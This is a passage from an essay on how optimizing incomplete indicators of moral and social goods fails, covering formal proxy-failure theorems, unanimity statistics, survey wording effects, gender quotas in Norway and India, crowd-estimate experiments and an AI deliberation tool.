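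An unmeasured good's reaching its minimum need not be a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". They therefore looked for a condition that would guarantee harm. The condition is that the set of states that are achievable with the available resources and have at least a given level of value is compact. Here, this means roughly that nobody can keep moving in any one direction without running out of resources or dropping below that level. They prove in their second theorem that this condition, which Neth calls Compactness, holds for every level of value exactly when optimizing any incomplete indicator can push value below any given level, provided that some unmeasured good can fall far enough.

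Happiness and beauty satisfy the condition. Happiness can never exceed 4.32, however much beauty the ministry gives up, so the final total gets worse the further beauty can fall. If the minimum for beauty were −1 instead of 0, the ministry would end with a total of about 3.29, and even the country that started at (2, 2), with a total of 4, would be worse off. If the minimum were −10, the total would be about −5.7.

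Neth also gives a case in which Compactness fails. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the indicator is y. Each extra unit of y requires giving up at most one unit of x and is always worth twice as much, so the ministry can sacrifice x for y indefinitely and the true value will keep rising with the indicator. Optimization is dangerous when a trade that was once worthwhile stops being so, because each further unit of the measured good adds less value or requires giving up more of something else.

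One of Neth's two objections to Compactness is that it is too weak to explain actual harm, since the theorem guarantees a loss only if the minimum of some unmeasured good is low enough. The country that starts at (2, 2) satisfies Compactness and still ends up better off, because beauty cannot fall below zero.

Neth also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any value function with a limit on how bad things can get. If nothing is worse than −100, then every feasible state is at least as good as −100, and the set of feasible states in the model is unbounded once the minimum values are set aside. But proxy failure, his term for an indicator whose maximization leads to bad outcomes, does not depend on unlimited badness. In the happiness and beauty example, he compresses the total into a range between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of situations. Compactness then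 fails, but maximizing happiness still sacrifices all the beauty and ends far from the best situation.

The second objection seems more important for moral indicators. Someone may well believe that there is a worst possible society and still want to know whether maximizing reported happiness could ruin a good one.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions in place of Compactness. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires that at least one unmeasured good be above its minimum in every attainable state with the greatest true value. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximizing the indicator never reaches the best attainable state. Minimal Balance is a fairly modest assumption about moral value, since it requires only that the best society we could have would contain something the indicator leaves out.

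He supports it by imagining the goods as parties bargaining over fixed resources. A good bargain would not leave every unrepresented party with nothing. The analogy makes the condition plausible, but a good is not a person with a claim to a share. One of Neth's counterexamples shows that a thing can matter and still deserve no resources. In it, x is valuable, but a unit of x takes eight times the resources of a unit of y and is worth half as much. The best attainable state therefore contains no x, and a ministry unaware of x would lose nothing by maximizing y.

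Minimal Balance also leaves open whether optimization is better than doing nothing. Actual Balance is the condition that some unmeasured good is above its minimum today and that every attainable state with that good at its minimum is worse than today's. If it holds, maximizing the indicator must eventually leave society worse off than it started. The country at (3, 3) meets this condition, because no situation without beauty has a total above 4.25 and the country already has 6. The country at (2, 2) has a total of only 4 and does not meet it.

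The argument assumes that existing arrangements already preserve something that no gain in the measured goods could replace. Neth connects this assumption with Chesterton's Fence, the advice not to remove a fence until one knows why it is there. Conservatives will accept the assumption more easily than reformers. In a starving country, a government that maximized food production and let every museum close might well leave people better off. The same policy could be a serious loss in a rich country, because there is more unmeasured value to destroy when the starting point is better.

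Compactness, by contrast, requires moral badness to be unlimited. Neth also shows that both balance conditions require less uniqueness of the value function than Compactness does.

He measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best attainable value and the value reached by maximizing the indicator, which is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, in the example. Actual proxy loss is the drop in value from the starting point, which is 1.75 for the country at (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, for the country at (2, 2). A ministry should be willing to give up as much as the ideal proxy loss, about 2.4 units of value, to measure beauty and maximize the true value instead of happiness alone.

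All these results describe the long run and don't establish how soon the harm begins. They also leave out uncertainty and other people's strategies. Neth adds that the optimizer may have less control than it has in the model. A democratic ministry certainly would, since it cannot move every unmeasured good to its minimum even by accident. Neth thinks it unwise to rely on this lack of control.

### Stopping short of the maximum

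One precaution is to limit how hard anyone optimizes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss it. The simplest of their own, more specific proposals is to hold every unmeasured good constant. If the ministry could protect beauty this way, it would stop at (3.58, 3) or (4, 2), depending on where it began, and both are improvements. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard when the list of unmeasured goods is long and largely unknown.

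They also suggest changing the indicator along the way. At (4, 2), the resources that produce a little more happiness would produce four times as much beauty, so it is time to start maximizing beauty. They prove that if the indicator always covers the goods with the highest and lowest return on resources, and everything else stays fixed, the process reaches the best attainable state. Neth objects that this requires someone to measure every good and how much each contributes to true value, and a ministry that could do so would hardly need an indicator.

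His alternative, which he calls chill optimization, is to maximize the best available indicator and stop when things start to get worse. This requires only a general sense of whether life is improving, but even that can be hard to get, because the damage may appear years later and a recession or natural disaster can make life worse while the policy is helping. The rule is sensible for a ministry that can reverse its decisions, but it works badly when the unmeasured loss is permanent, such as the death of a language.

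### When everyone agrees

Agreement among independent people is ordinarily good evidence, and it gets stronger as more of them agree. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that further agreement can instead weaken the evidence as agreement becomes complete, because a rare, hidden fault may have affected all the observations at once. An ordinary mixture of answers gives little reason to suspect such a fault, but perfect agreement may be easier to explain by the fault than by everyone separately getting the answer right.

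In a toy model, each judge decides a moral question correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. In 1 percent of cases, though, a common bias makes all the judges agree, and their verdict is right only half the time.

| Judges, all agreeing | Chance that the verdict is right | Chance that the bias produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 3% |
| 10 | 96% | 9% |
| 20 | 77% | 47% |
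| 30 | 55% | 89% |

The row for twenty judges is easier to understand as counts out of 1,000 separate questions. About 990 are free of the bias, and twenty judges who are each right 80 percent of the time will all be right on only about 11 of these. The other 10 involve the bias, so all of them produce unanimous verdicts, about 5 of which are right. A ministry that keeps only unanimous verdicts therefore has about 21, of which about 16 are right. Practically all verdicts of sixteen to four would be right, because in this toy case any dissenting vote proves that the bias was absent.

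Gunn and colleagues applied the same reasoning to police line-ups. From an eyewitness experiment, they assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent. In a badly run line-up, a witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time whether or not he is guilty. If 1 percent of line-ups are bad and half of all suspects are guilty, confidence in the suspect's guilt begins to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95 percent. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is bad, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

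Gunn and colleagues find the same intuition in ancient Jewish law. According to the Talmud, a defendant was acquitted if all the judges of the Sanhedrin, a court with 23 members for most capital cases, found him guilty. The Talmud's own explanation is that the court had to wait until the next day in the hope of finding arguments for the defence. Gunn and colleagues conclude that the rule had a sound statistical basis, though they acknowledge that judges who talk to each other do not reach independent verdicts.

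A critical post on a Columbia University statistics blog, also called *Too good to be true*, focuses mainly on independence too. It notes that the study contains no data from real line-ups, and suggests that the result probably depends heavily on an independence assumption. This is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but a weaker reason to trust unanimity, because people who influence one another can all make the same mistake without any rare fault.

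The more serious limit is that unanimity is not suspicious when the question is easy. *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016), a news release from the University of Adelaide, quotes Derek Abbott, one of the study's co-authors, who gives the example of witnesses whom the suspect had held hostage for a month. They would all recognize him, so their agreement should not raise suspicion. In the toy case, if each judge is right 99.9 percent of the time instead of 80, a unanimous verdict from thirty judges is right 99.5 percent of the time. Near-total agreement that torturing children for fun is wrong is therefore no cause for concern, but the same agreement about immigration policy would be, because we would expect well-informed people who were free to speak to disagree.

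The curve also depends on how the bias affects judgments. If the shared bias led to the right answer 80 percent of the time, confidence would settle near 80 percent as judges were added. Gunn and colleagues describe another case, in which the fault makes each observation less accurate but still informative. Confidence then falls at first and eventually rises again as the weak evidence accumulates. Adding judges would help in that case, but not when they all repeat the same prejudice.

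Gunn and colleagues recommend an upper limit as well as a lower one for decisions that depend on a threshold. A ministry that adopts reforms with at least 70 percent support might first investigate any contested reform that receives more than 97 percent. It could ask whether people answered in private, or whether they had all heard the same broadcast. Independence also matters for Huemer's argument from the spread of liberal values. The movement of many societies in the same direction is strong evidence if they reasoned their way there separately, but much weaker if a few powerful countries influenced all the others.

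### How wide should the circle be?

Past expansions of moral concern look like progress largely because they removed bad reasons for exclusion. People came to see race, sex and religion as irrelevant to whether someone matters morally. While such exclusions remain, the number of groups a society includes is a reasonable indicator of moral improvement. Once they are gone, anything still excluded may be excluded for a good reason, such as having no experiences and nothing that could go well or badly for it. Adding these candidates would raise the number as much as earlier additions did, but in this new regime the increase would no longer indicate moral improvement.

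Buchanan and Powell allow for this, because they treat inclusion as only one kind of progress, which can increase while another declines. They are also wary of accounts that fix the content of morality in advance, because people can be wrong about what it demands. A better understanding of who has moral standing might sometimes lead people to remove something from the moral circle, as when they stop attributing feelings to a sacred river.

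The forum essay *Beyond the Expanding Circle* argues more directly that expansion is not always progress and that moral concern can be overextended. It also distinguishes the number of beings inside the circle from the weight each receives. Much of the progress consisted of giving more weight to people already inside the circle, since societies rarely treated women, for example, as having no moral standing. Some beings have even had negative weight, such as enemy soldiers whose destruction people regarded as good in itself. Raising their weight to zero would be an improvement, but it would not bring them into the circle.

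The number of groups protected and the weight each receives can compete for resources, as happiness and beauty do. Suppose an office with 100 inspectors protects ten vulnerable groups, and the government judges it by how many groups it covers. If the office adds forty groups, the indicator rises from ten to fifty, but the number of inspectors per group falls from ten to two. If nobody measures the weight each group receives, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem predicts that this weight will fall to the minimum needed to count a group as covered.

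Singer's principle that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration gives defenders of a wide circle a good reply to the charge that their ideal is excessive. A stone has no interests, so the principle gives it no consideration. A society that protected stones would be mistaken about stones, but that wouldn't show that the circle should exclude any being with interests. On this view, expansion remains an improvement until the circle includes every being that has interests. But a count of protected categories can't show when society has reached that point.

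Uncertainty complicates the reply, since nobody knows exactly which beings have interests. A defender of wide circles can argue that excluding a being that suffers is much worse than including one that doesn't. This justifies including doubtful cases, but only up to a point if inclusion has any downside. In a toy calculation, including a group brings a benefit of 100 if its members can suffer and a loss of 5 whether or not they can. The expected gain is 45 if the chance that they can suffer is 50 percent, zero if it is 5 percent, and −4 if it is 1 percent. A society that admitted groups from most to least probable would gain from each group above 5 percent and lose from each one below it, even as the number of groups included kept rising.

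People therefore disagree about how far to expand moral concern partly because they disagree about what this takes from those already included. Someone who thinks concern for insects takes nothing away from people will set a very wide limit, wider than someone who thinks it takes money and attention from the poor. The losses could also grow as more beings are included, especially if some could multiply at will, as copyable digital minds might.

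## Causal failure: raising the indicator without raising the goal

A ministry can run into regressional and extremal failure just by reading scores and choosing among them. Acting to raise a score adds the risk of raising it without advancing the goal. Regions where people report high life satisfaction may be better places to live, but reported satisfaction can rise in a region that hasn't become any better to live in.

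### Observing a high score and setting one

Let M be a person's answer to the life-satisfaction question and G how well that person's life is going, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. As a toy case, suppose that the two follow normal distributions and have a correlation of 0.7. If a researcher comes across someone who answered one unit above average, the best guess is that this person's life is going 0.7 units better than average. In symbols:

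E[G | M = m] = 0.7m

Here E stands for the expected value, and the bar means "given that". Now suppose that an interviewer writes down the same number m for everyone, whatever they said. Nobody's life changes, so the expected value of G is simply the average, which is zero, whichever number the interviewer picks:

E[G | do(M = m)] = 0

The "do" means that someone has set M to m from outside and left everything that doesn't depend on M as it was. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this notation standard.

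A ministry therefore still gains 0.7 units of G for each unit of M when it selects people with high scores, but it gains no G when it sets the scores itself. A larger survey won't show which equation is correct, because both are compatible with a correlation of 0.7, even among a million people.

M and G may be correlated because a good life causes a high answer, or because something else, such as good health, causes both. In either case, setting M does nothing for G, so an interviewer who writes down a 9 does not improve anyone's life. But an indicator can also be a cause of its goal. A woman who takes a seat on a council may gain a say in local affairs because of the seat, so a government might do some good by directly setting the share of seats held by women. Finding out whether it does takes an experiment, or something close to one.

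Ministries run schemes and seldom write down the answers themselves. The best way to find out what a scheme does is usually a randomized trial, which decides by lottery who takes part, but a trial that measures M shows only the scheme's effect on M. Suppose a counselling service raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points because clients cope better, and by another 0.3 points because the counsellors hand out the questionnaire and clients want to please them. The trial will correctly show a gain of 0.5 points, and the ministry will credit the service with two and a half times the benefit it produced. If a separate office asked the question by post, the result would probably be closer to 0.2.

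Even a ministry that understands the causes correctly can change the relationship it relies on. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills in one area will alter the wind. Similarly, if living in a small town made people more satisfied, a ministry could move people to small towns, but the towns would no longer be small after a million people had moved.

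### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant draw three causal diagrams, which differ in where the regulator acts.

In the diagram called shared cause intervention, some factor X affects both the goal and the indicator, and the regulator acts on X. Suppose that schooling for girls increases both the share of seats that women win and the say that women have at home and at work. A government that brings schooling in every province up to the same high level will raise both the indicator and the goal. This is a success, but it also removes the differences in schooling that made seat share a useful indicator of women's say. If the correlation across provinces was 0.7 and came entirely from schooling, it falls to about 0.37 when the government halves the spread in schooling, and to zero when it removes the spread. The remaining differences in seat share come from things like the parties'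 rules for choosing candidates. If the government then picks the province with the most women in its assembly as a model for the others, that province is no more likely than any other to be the one where women have the most say.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which weakens the correlation between scores on two tests. They point out that the overall outcome need not be worse than if nobody had intervened. The harm comes from continuing to rely on the indicator afterwards.

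Intermediary intervention is less benign. The goal affects the indicator through an intermediate factor X, and the regulator acts on X. How well a person's life is going affects their mood during the interview, and their mood affects the answer. If the ministry's interviewers hand out a gift at the door, moods improve and answers rise. In the extreme case, where the gift puts everyone in the same good mood, people's answers no longer depend on how well their lives are going. Krueger and Schkade's example of the dime suggests that the gift could be very small.

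The third diagram is metric manipulation, in which the regulator changes the indicator and nothing else. Suppose that 48 percent of people agree that a practice is wrong, 32 percent disagree and 20 percent are unsure. If the ministry drops the unsure from its count, agreement rises to 60 percent without anyone changing their mind. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters grades. If the teacher alters only some of them, the grades become less useful without becoming useless, and the same is true if the ministry drops the unsure on only some questions. (When the people being graded do the altering, the failure is adversarial.)

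The ministry needs a new indicator after an intervention under any of the three diagrams. Unless it was a shared-cause intervention, the ministry also needs to correct its belief that it has achieved something.

### Garrabrant's test

Garrabrant distinguishes causal failure from the other kinds by noting that it goes away if one only samples worlds in which the score is high, without making it high. Among regions where no interviewer hands out gifts, people in those with higher life satisfaction scores have better lives, by 0.7 units for each unit of score. Causal failure arises when the ministry produces the high scores itself.

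Based on this test, he advises a ministry to choose among existing options where it can, and otherwise to check first that the indicator causes the goal. A ministry can use regions' scores to pick a well-run one where young doctors can train, but improving a badly run region requires intervention, so the ministry should check causation first.

The test works only if nobody has already tampered with the sampled worlds. Suppose five regions out of a hundred hand out gifts that raise their average scores by three standard deviations. About four of the five highest-scoring regions will then be ones that gave gifts, and life there will be only slightly better than average. A ministry that merely looks for the best region to imitate will run into a failure that looks regressional, because the effect of other offices' gifts on the scores acts as measurement error in its comparison.

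Manheim and Garrabrant also note that a regulator may wrongly think the goal directly causes the indicator when a third factor causes both. This mistake can make regressional or extremal failure worse when the regulator selects on the indicator, but it produces causal failure only if the regulator intervenes.

### Survey questions that change the answers

Changing the questionnaire may be the easiest way to raise reported life satisfaction. In *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (2012), Angus Deaton used Gallup's daily surveys, which began in January 2008, to track Americans' well-being through the financial crisis. He found that people rated their lives lower when the interviewer had first asked them about politics. Asking about politics first lowered ratings much more than even the worst of the crisis did, and it also affected answers to much later questions.

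This should alarm a ministry that ranks policies by cost per WELLBY. Suppose moving the life-satisfaction question ahead of the political ones raised the average answer by 0.3 points in a country of 50 million adults. The change would count as 15 million WELLBYs a year for the price of reprinting a form, a lower cost per WELLBY than any health service could achieve.

Question order can also change what an answer depends on. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and Communication*, asked American students how happy they were in general and about their dating. The two answers were much more closely related when the dating question came first, presumably because dating was still on the students' minds. This kind of change is harder to notice than a jump in the average, because two surveys could produce the same average even if one of them mostly measured how people felt about their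 dating.

More recent work examines the wording of a single question, the Cantril ladder, which asks people to imagine a ladder whose bottom is the worst possible life for them and whose top is the best, and to say where they stand. Gallup asks this question in more than 140 countries, and the annual country rankings in the *World Happiness Report* rely on it. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,581 adults in the United Kingdom to five versions of the question. One was the original, another left out the ladder, and a third also left out the words "bottom" and "top". The last two asked about the happiest or the most harmonious life instead of the best possible one. After answering, people described in their own words what the top of the scale meant to them and said which level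 they would like to be at.

With the original ladder, 17.3 percent of the words people used came from standard word lists for power and money. Removing the ladder reduced this share by 6 percentage points, and removing "bottom" and "top" as well reduced it by 10.3. Without the ladder, people still mentioned money, but more often as security and comfort than as being rich. People asked about harmony mentioned relationships and balance, and the original ladder produced more than three times as many words about power and money as the harmony question did.

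The level people wanted to be at also differed, averaging 8.4 on the original ladder and 8.9 when the ladder was removed. Fewer than a third of those who saw the original wanted to be at the top, although the top was defined as the best possible life for them. A ministry that pushed ladder scores towards 10 would therefore push most people past the level they said they wanted, unless they had misunderstood the question, in which case it isn't clear what the ministry would be raising.

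These results concern what people had in mind and preferred. They don't establish that the wording changed how people rated their lives, so they are weaker evidence of causal failure than Deaton's. Nilsson and colleagues came closest to showing this when they estimated how strongly people's ratings were associated with their perceived place in society, after adjusting for age and gender. The coefficient was 0.54 for the original ladder, 0.43 without the ladder and 0.31 for the question about happiness. The first gap could be due to chance, but the second probably isn't. A policy that made people feel they had moved up in society might therefore raise their ladder scores more than their answers about happiness. It also couldn't work for everyone, since one person moves up in a ranking only if another moves down.

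The British question about life satisfaction doesn't mention a ladder, and Nilsson and colleagues think such questions probably avoid some of the associations with power and wealth. However, answers to the two questions correlate at about 0.75, and earlier work found that people also think of wealth more when asked about life satisfaction than about harmony. Keeping a survey's wording and question order fixed prevents a ministry from gaining points by changing them, but respondents can still change their own standards over the years.

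### Quotas in Norwegian boardrooms

A gender quota sets by law the share of seats held by women, which is an indicator of inclusion. It also advances the underlying goal only if having women in those seats changes something beyond who holds them, and the best-known evidence on this is mixed.

In late 2003, Norway passed a law requiring public limited companies to have at least 40 percent of each gender on their boards. It was supposed to bring more women into top positions throughout the corporate sector and narrow the gender gap in earnings there. Bertrand, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Glass Ceiling*, followed women's careers after the reform. The women who joined boards after it were better qualified in many observable ways than the women who had served before, despite a common fear that companies would have to appoint unqualified women. The pay gap within boards also narrowed.

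Very little changed outside the boardroom. Bertrand and colleagues found no robust evidence that other women employed in the same companies benefited. Women who had similar qualifications to board members but no seat saw no clear gain either. Young women did not enrol in business degrees in greater numbers. Women who had just completed graduate business degrees did somewhat better in their early careers than before, but women with graduate science degrees did too, so the quota was probably not the reason. Sissel Jensen, who co-wrote the study, said in Kilden's *Gender quotas on corporate boards* (2023) that the law had no effect outside boardrooms.

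Not everyone reads the evidence on board quotas this way. IZA World of Labor's *Gender quotas on corporate boards of directors*, a research review, reports as a key finding that women on boards increase gender diversity among top executives. It also says that quotas do little to enlarge the pool of women with senior executive experience. Both could be true if companies promote a few more of the women who are already close to the top, but that would still be far less than the Norwegian law was meant to achieve.

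### Reserved seats in Indian villages

India amended its constitution in 1993 to reserve for women a third of the seats on village councils and a third of the posts of chief councillor, or *pradhan*. Before each election in the state of West Bengal, officials listed the councils by serial number and reserved the post of pradhan in every third one. Because a council's serial number has nothing to do with its voters' opinions, the choice was effectively random, and comparing reserved with unreserved councils comes close to measuring E[G | do(M = m)]. Comparing villages that chose a woman with villages that chose a man would have measured only E[G | M = m], since villages that chose women were probably friendlier to women to begin with.

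In *Powerful Women*, Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2009) studied what happened when a reservation ended. While it lasts, women hold every reserved post by law, so we can't learn anything about the voters from the share of women. In the 2008 elections for open posts, women became pradhan in 18.5 percent of the councils that had been reserved for the previous ten years, compared with 11 percent of those that had never been reserved. The lasting increase was thus 7.5 percentage points, which is a small fraction of the increase under the quota but a large gain on 11 percent.

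They also tested attitudes directly. Villagers heard a recorded speech by an imaginary pradhan and a description of one facing a decision, then judged how effective the leader was. In each village, the leader was male for half the villagers and female for the other half, with everything else identical. Other tests measured how quickly people could pair male and female names with leadership or domestic tasks, and pictures of male and female politicians with good or bad words. The table shows the results for men.

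| Men's bias in favour of male leaders | In villages never reserved | Change in villages ever reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of an identical leader's effectiveness (standard deviations) | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Speed of pairing men with leadership (test score) | 0.11 | −0.08 |
| Speed of pairing male politicians with good words (test score) | 0.09 | +0.01 |
| Stated feeling towards male rather than female leaders (points out of 10) | 1.4 | +0.2 |

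Men who had lived under a female pradhan no longer thought women less effective as leaders, and they associated leadership less strongly with men. But their stated dislike of female leaders did not fall and, if anything, grew. Beaman and colleagues interpret this as a backlash against being forced to elect women, and trace it to councils where the post was reserved both for women and for the scheduled castes, a disadvantaged minority. Women's attitudes to female leaders hardly changed on any of these tests.

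So even within one study, the quota led villagers to judge women more fairly but not to welcome them more as leaders, and whether it succeeded depends on which of these was the goal.

The next generation seems to have gained more. *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used 8,453 surveys of adolescents and parents in 495 villages. Parents across these villages had lower ambitions for daughters than for sons. According to *Changing Teenage Girls' Aspirations and Educational Attainment through Increased Female Representation*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, the gap was 0.68 standard deviations in villages that had never had a female leader and 0.14 standard deviations smaller where the post had been reserved for women twice. That is about a fifth smaller, though one version of the paper's abstract gives 25 percent.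 The gap in the adolescents' own ambitions shrank by 32 percent.

Behaviour changed as well. In villages where the leadership had never been reserved for women, boys were 6 percent more likely than girls to attend school, and girls spent 79 minutes a day more on household chores. After two terms of female leadership, the gap in education had disappeared and the gap in chores was 18 minutes smaller.

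### Why one quota spread and the other didn't

Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured. The Norwegian study looked mainly at careers and pay, while the Indian studies looked at attitudes, aspirations and schooling. The 2012 study found no change in young women's labour-market opportunities in India either, and concluded that the female leaders had worked mainly as role models. A Norwegian study of teenage girls' ambitions might have found an effect that payroll data don't show.

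But the two quotas also gave women different kinds of contact with the people they were meant to affect. The pradhan is the only full-time member of a village council and has considerable control over decisions about roads, water and who receives government benefits. Beaman and colleagues argue that voters who have never seen a woman lead regard electing one as a risk, and that a quota gives them the information they lack. Their results support this, because the improvement in men's judgments was concentrated among men who knew the pradhan's name. A company's employees, by contrast, may never meet its board, and most Norwegians in 2003 had already seen women in positions of power. If women's seats advance the goal mainly by providing this information, the Norwegian quota had much less of it to provide.

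The difference between politics and business doesn't fully explain when quotas work. In the early 1990s, Norway also legislated for more equal representation in local government. The economists Benny Geys and Rune Sørensen studied the consequences over about twenty years and found little effect on policy, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *Meagre policy effects of gender quotas* (2020). Local policy is a different goal from villagers' attitudes, so the finding doesn't contradict the Indian results, but it suggests that the setting matters at least as much as whether the seats are political or corporate.

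*Can role model women in politics help married women reduce suicides* describes an earlier study in which Brazilian cities that elected women as mayors went on to have more women in well-paid management jobs in public organizations. The mayors appointed women as top managers, who in turn appointed women as middle managers. The study did not find the same result in private organizations, where mayors make no appointments.

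A government considering a quota could use these studies to ask how filling the seats is supposed to affect everyone else, and whether that mechanism exists in its own case. Like the Indian researchers, it could also keep tracking posts that the quota doesn't cover, where the share of women still depends on what voters or employers think. Some people would reply that a fair share of seats is itself part of inclusion. If so, the Norwegian law achieved something even if nothing else changed.

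### Agreement without better judgment

Agreement is easy to produce because people tend to move towards one another's opinions once they learn them. In a toy example, five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Their estimates are 60, 80, 110, 130 and 170, which average 110. Each person then hears the average and moves their estimate halfway towards it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
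| Estimates | 60, 80, 110, 130, 170 | 85, 95, 110, 120, 140 |
| Distance from lowest to highest | 110 | 55 |
| Error of the group's average | 10 | 10 |
| Average error of the individuals | 34 | 18 |

By the consensus indicator, disagreement has halved. The group's average is exactly as wrong as before.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found something similar when they asked students in Zurich factual questions about Swiss geography and crime and had them revise their estimates over several rounds. Some students saw none of the others' answers, some saw the average, and some saw every answer. The estimates of those who saw other people's answers moved closer together, but the group's estimate did not become correspondingly more accurate. The students also became more confident, which makes their agreement look more trustworthy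 to an outsider than it is. A narrower range of estimates can also exclude the true value. If the true value in the toy example were 150, it would lie within the range before the exchange and above it afterwards.

The psychologist Simon Farrell replied in the same year, in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, that the typical individual had become more accurate. The last row of the table shows how both results can be right. People who move towards a fairly good average usually become more accurate, even if the average does not change. A ministry should welcome the exchange if it wants citizens to be better informed, but if it wants to learn from them, it should collect their opinions before the exchange.

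Later experiments found that the group can gain too. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, let people see only the answers of a few neighbours in a network. When everyone had equally many connections, the group's average became more accurate, because people with accurate first estimates tended to change them less and so pulled the others towards the truth. When one person was connected to everybody, the result depended on whether that person was right. Navajas and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, had members of an audience discuss questions in groups of five. Averaging the conclusions of a few such groups was more accurate than averaging the whole crowd's separate answers.

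Social influence therefore doesn't have to produce causal failure, but it does when people change their answers for reasons unconnected with the truth. Researchers could distinguish the two cases in all these experiments because the questions had known answers, but they can't check a poll on whether a practice is wrong in the same way.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI system that tries to produce agreement on political and moral questions. A team led by Google DeepMind researchers built it and named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that an agreement is legitimate when people reach it through the better argument and without coercion.

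Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question of public policy. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members write criticisms of the winning draft, and the system uses these to draft and choose a revised statement. At every stage the system looks for the statement that the group is most likely to endorse, so M is predicted endorsement.

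Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators more often than not, and groups were less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

This process involves selection followed quickly by intervention. Picking a draft by its predicted endorsement doesn't change anyone's mind, although regressional failure will make the winner somewhat less popular than predicted. Showing people the winner and asking for their opinions again is an intervention, and it can raise agreement for good or bad reasons. Members may discover that they shared more than they had thought, or find that a criticism resolved their worry. But they may also agree because they defer to a well-written text or because the text is vague. More people will endorse "The council should treat drivers and cyclists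 fairly" than "the council should close the high street to cars on Sundays", but the first statement doesn't settle what the council should do.

Tessler and colleagues have evidence against the less flattering explanations. Readers rated the system's statements as clearer and more informative than the mediators', which would be surprising if they had preferred the system's statements for being vague. An analysis of the texts also found that the revised statements took up dissenters' criticisms while respecting the majority's position, which would have been unnecessary if the system produced agreement by pressing the minority to conform. This is good evidence about the statements, but it is less conclusive about the people, since a dissenter may endorse a statement that mentions her objection without being persuaded of the rest. A ministry could find out more by asking members privately some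 weeks later what they think and why, and comparing their answers with those of people who had only read one another's opinions.

Habermas's own theory suggests a deeper objection. It is about people giving each other reasons and answering them, and the members of these groups never spoke to one another. The system read what they wrote and returned a text designed to be acceptable. Defenders can reply that human mediators often carry messages between parties who won't sit in the same room, and that a shy member may influence the system more than she would have influenced a debate. That reply seems fair when everyone knows the relevant facts and the difficulty is finding terms that all can accept. It is weaker when the members are wrong about the facts, because the system does not check them. If all the members of a group believe that a harmless minority is dangerous, a statement that repeats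 the belief will score better than one that corrects it.

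## Adversarial failure: people and institutions that gain from a high score

Once a ministry attaches money, rank or attention to a score, charities, employers and governments have their own reasons to raise it. They usually know their own affairs better than the ministry does, and they can change tactics when it changes the rules. Adversarial failure can therefore continue even after the ministry has corrected for luck and worked out what causes what.

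### Exploiting a rule, and being paid to raise a score

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who take advantage of a selection rule for their own ends from agents the regulator has given an incentive to raise the score. They call the first case adversarial misalignment and consider it the closest to Campbell's law.

Suppose a ministry will pick the policy with the highest predicted life satisfaction from a shortlist drawn up by a consultancy. Each policy is either good for people or not, overrated by the prediction or not, and profitable for the consultancy or not, and all eight combinations are equally common. A policy scores one point for being good and one for being overrated. The consultancy shortlists only policies that are both overrated and profitable, or neither. The top scorers are good and overrated. Only half of them would have been profitable for the consultancy without the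 shortlist, but now all of them are, even though the consultancy hasn't falsified anything.

In symbols, with R for the regulator and A for the agent:

M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A × X

X is the error in the regulator's indicator, and the agent selects options for which its own goal multiplied by that error is high. If the error averages zero, the options it keeps do not, on average, serve its goal any better. The agent benefits only when the regulator selects on M_R, because high scorers tend to have high errors and the agent's selection has made those errors correlate with its own goal. The ministry in the example can still get policies as good as before, but when errors vary in size, the shortlist favours options with large errors, which makes the ministry's regressional failure worse.

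Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect when the regulator itself supplies the incentive. The name comes from a story in which British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to kill them and collect it. The reward is said to have left more cobras than before, although Manheim and Garrabrant call the story only "supposedly" historical. In their model, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's indicator. The cobra breeders wanted money and had no particular interest in public safety before or after the reward was introduced.

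Agents can deliberately cause any of the other three kinds of failure. Suppose the ministry pays job centres for each point by which their clients' life satisfaction rises between enrolment and a follow-up survey. A centre could produce a regressional failure by enrolling people on their worst days. If the survey has a reliability of 0.6, people who score 2 points below average at enrolment will on average score only 1.2 points below it at follow-up, so the centre is paid for a gain of 0.8 points without helping anyone. The centre could also hold its follow-up interviews on payday, which would be a causal failure. Or it could steer clients into a closed religious community whose members all answer 10 and may not feel free to answer anything else. That would be an extremal failure, because it takes the scores into a range nobody has checked.

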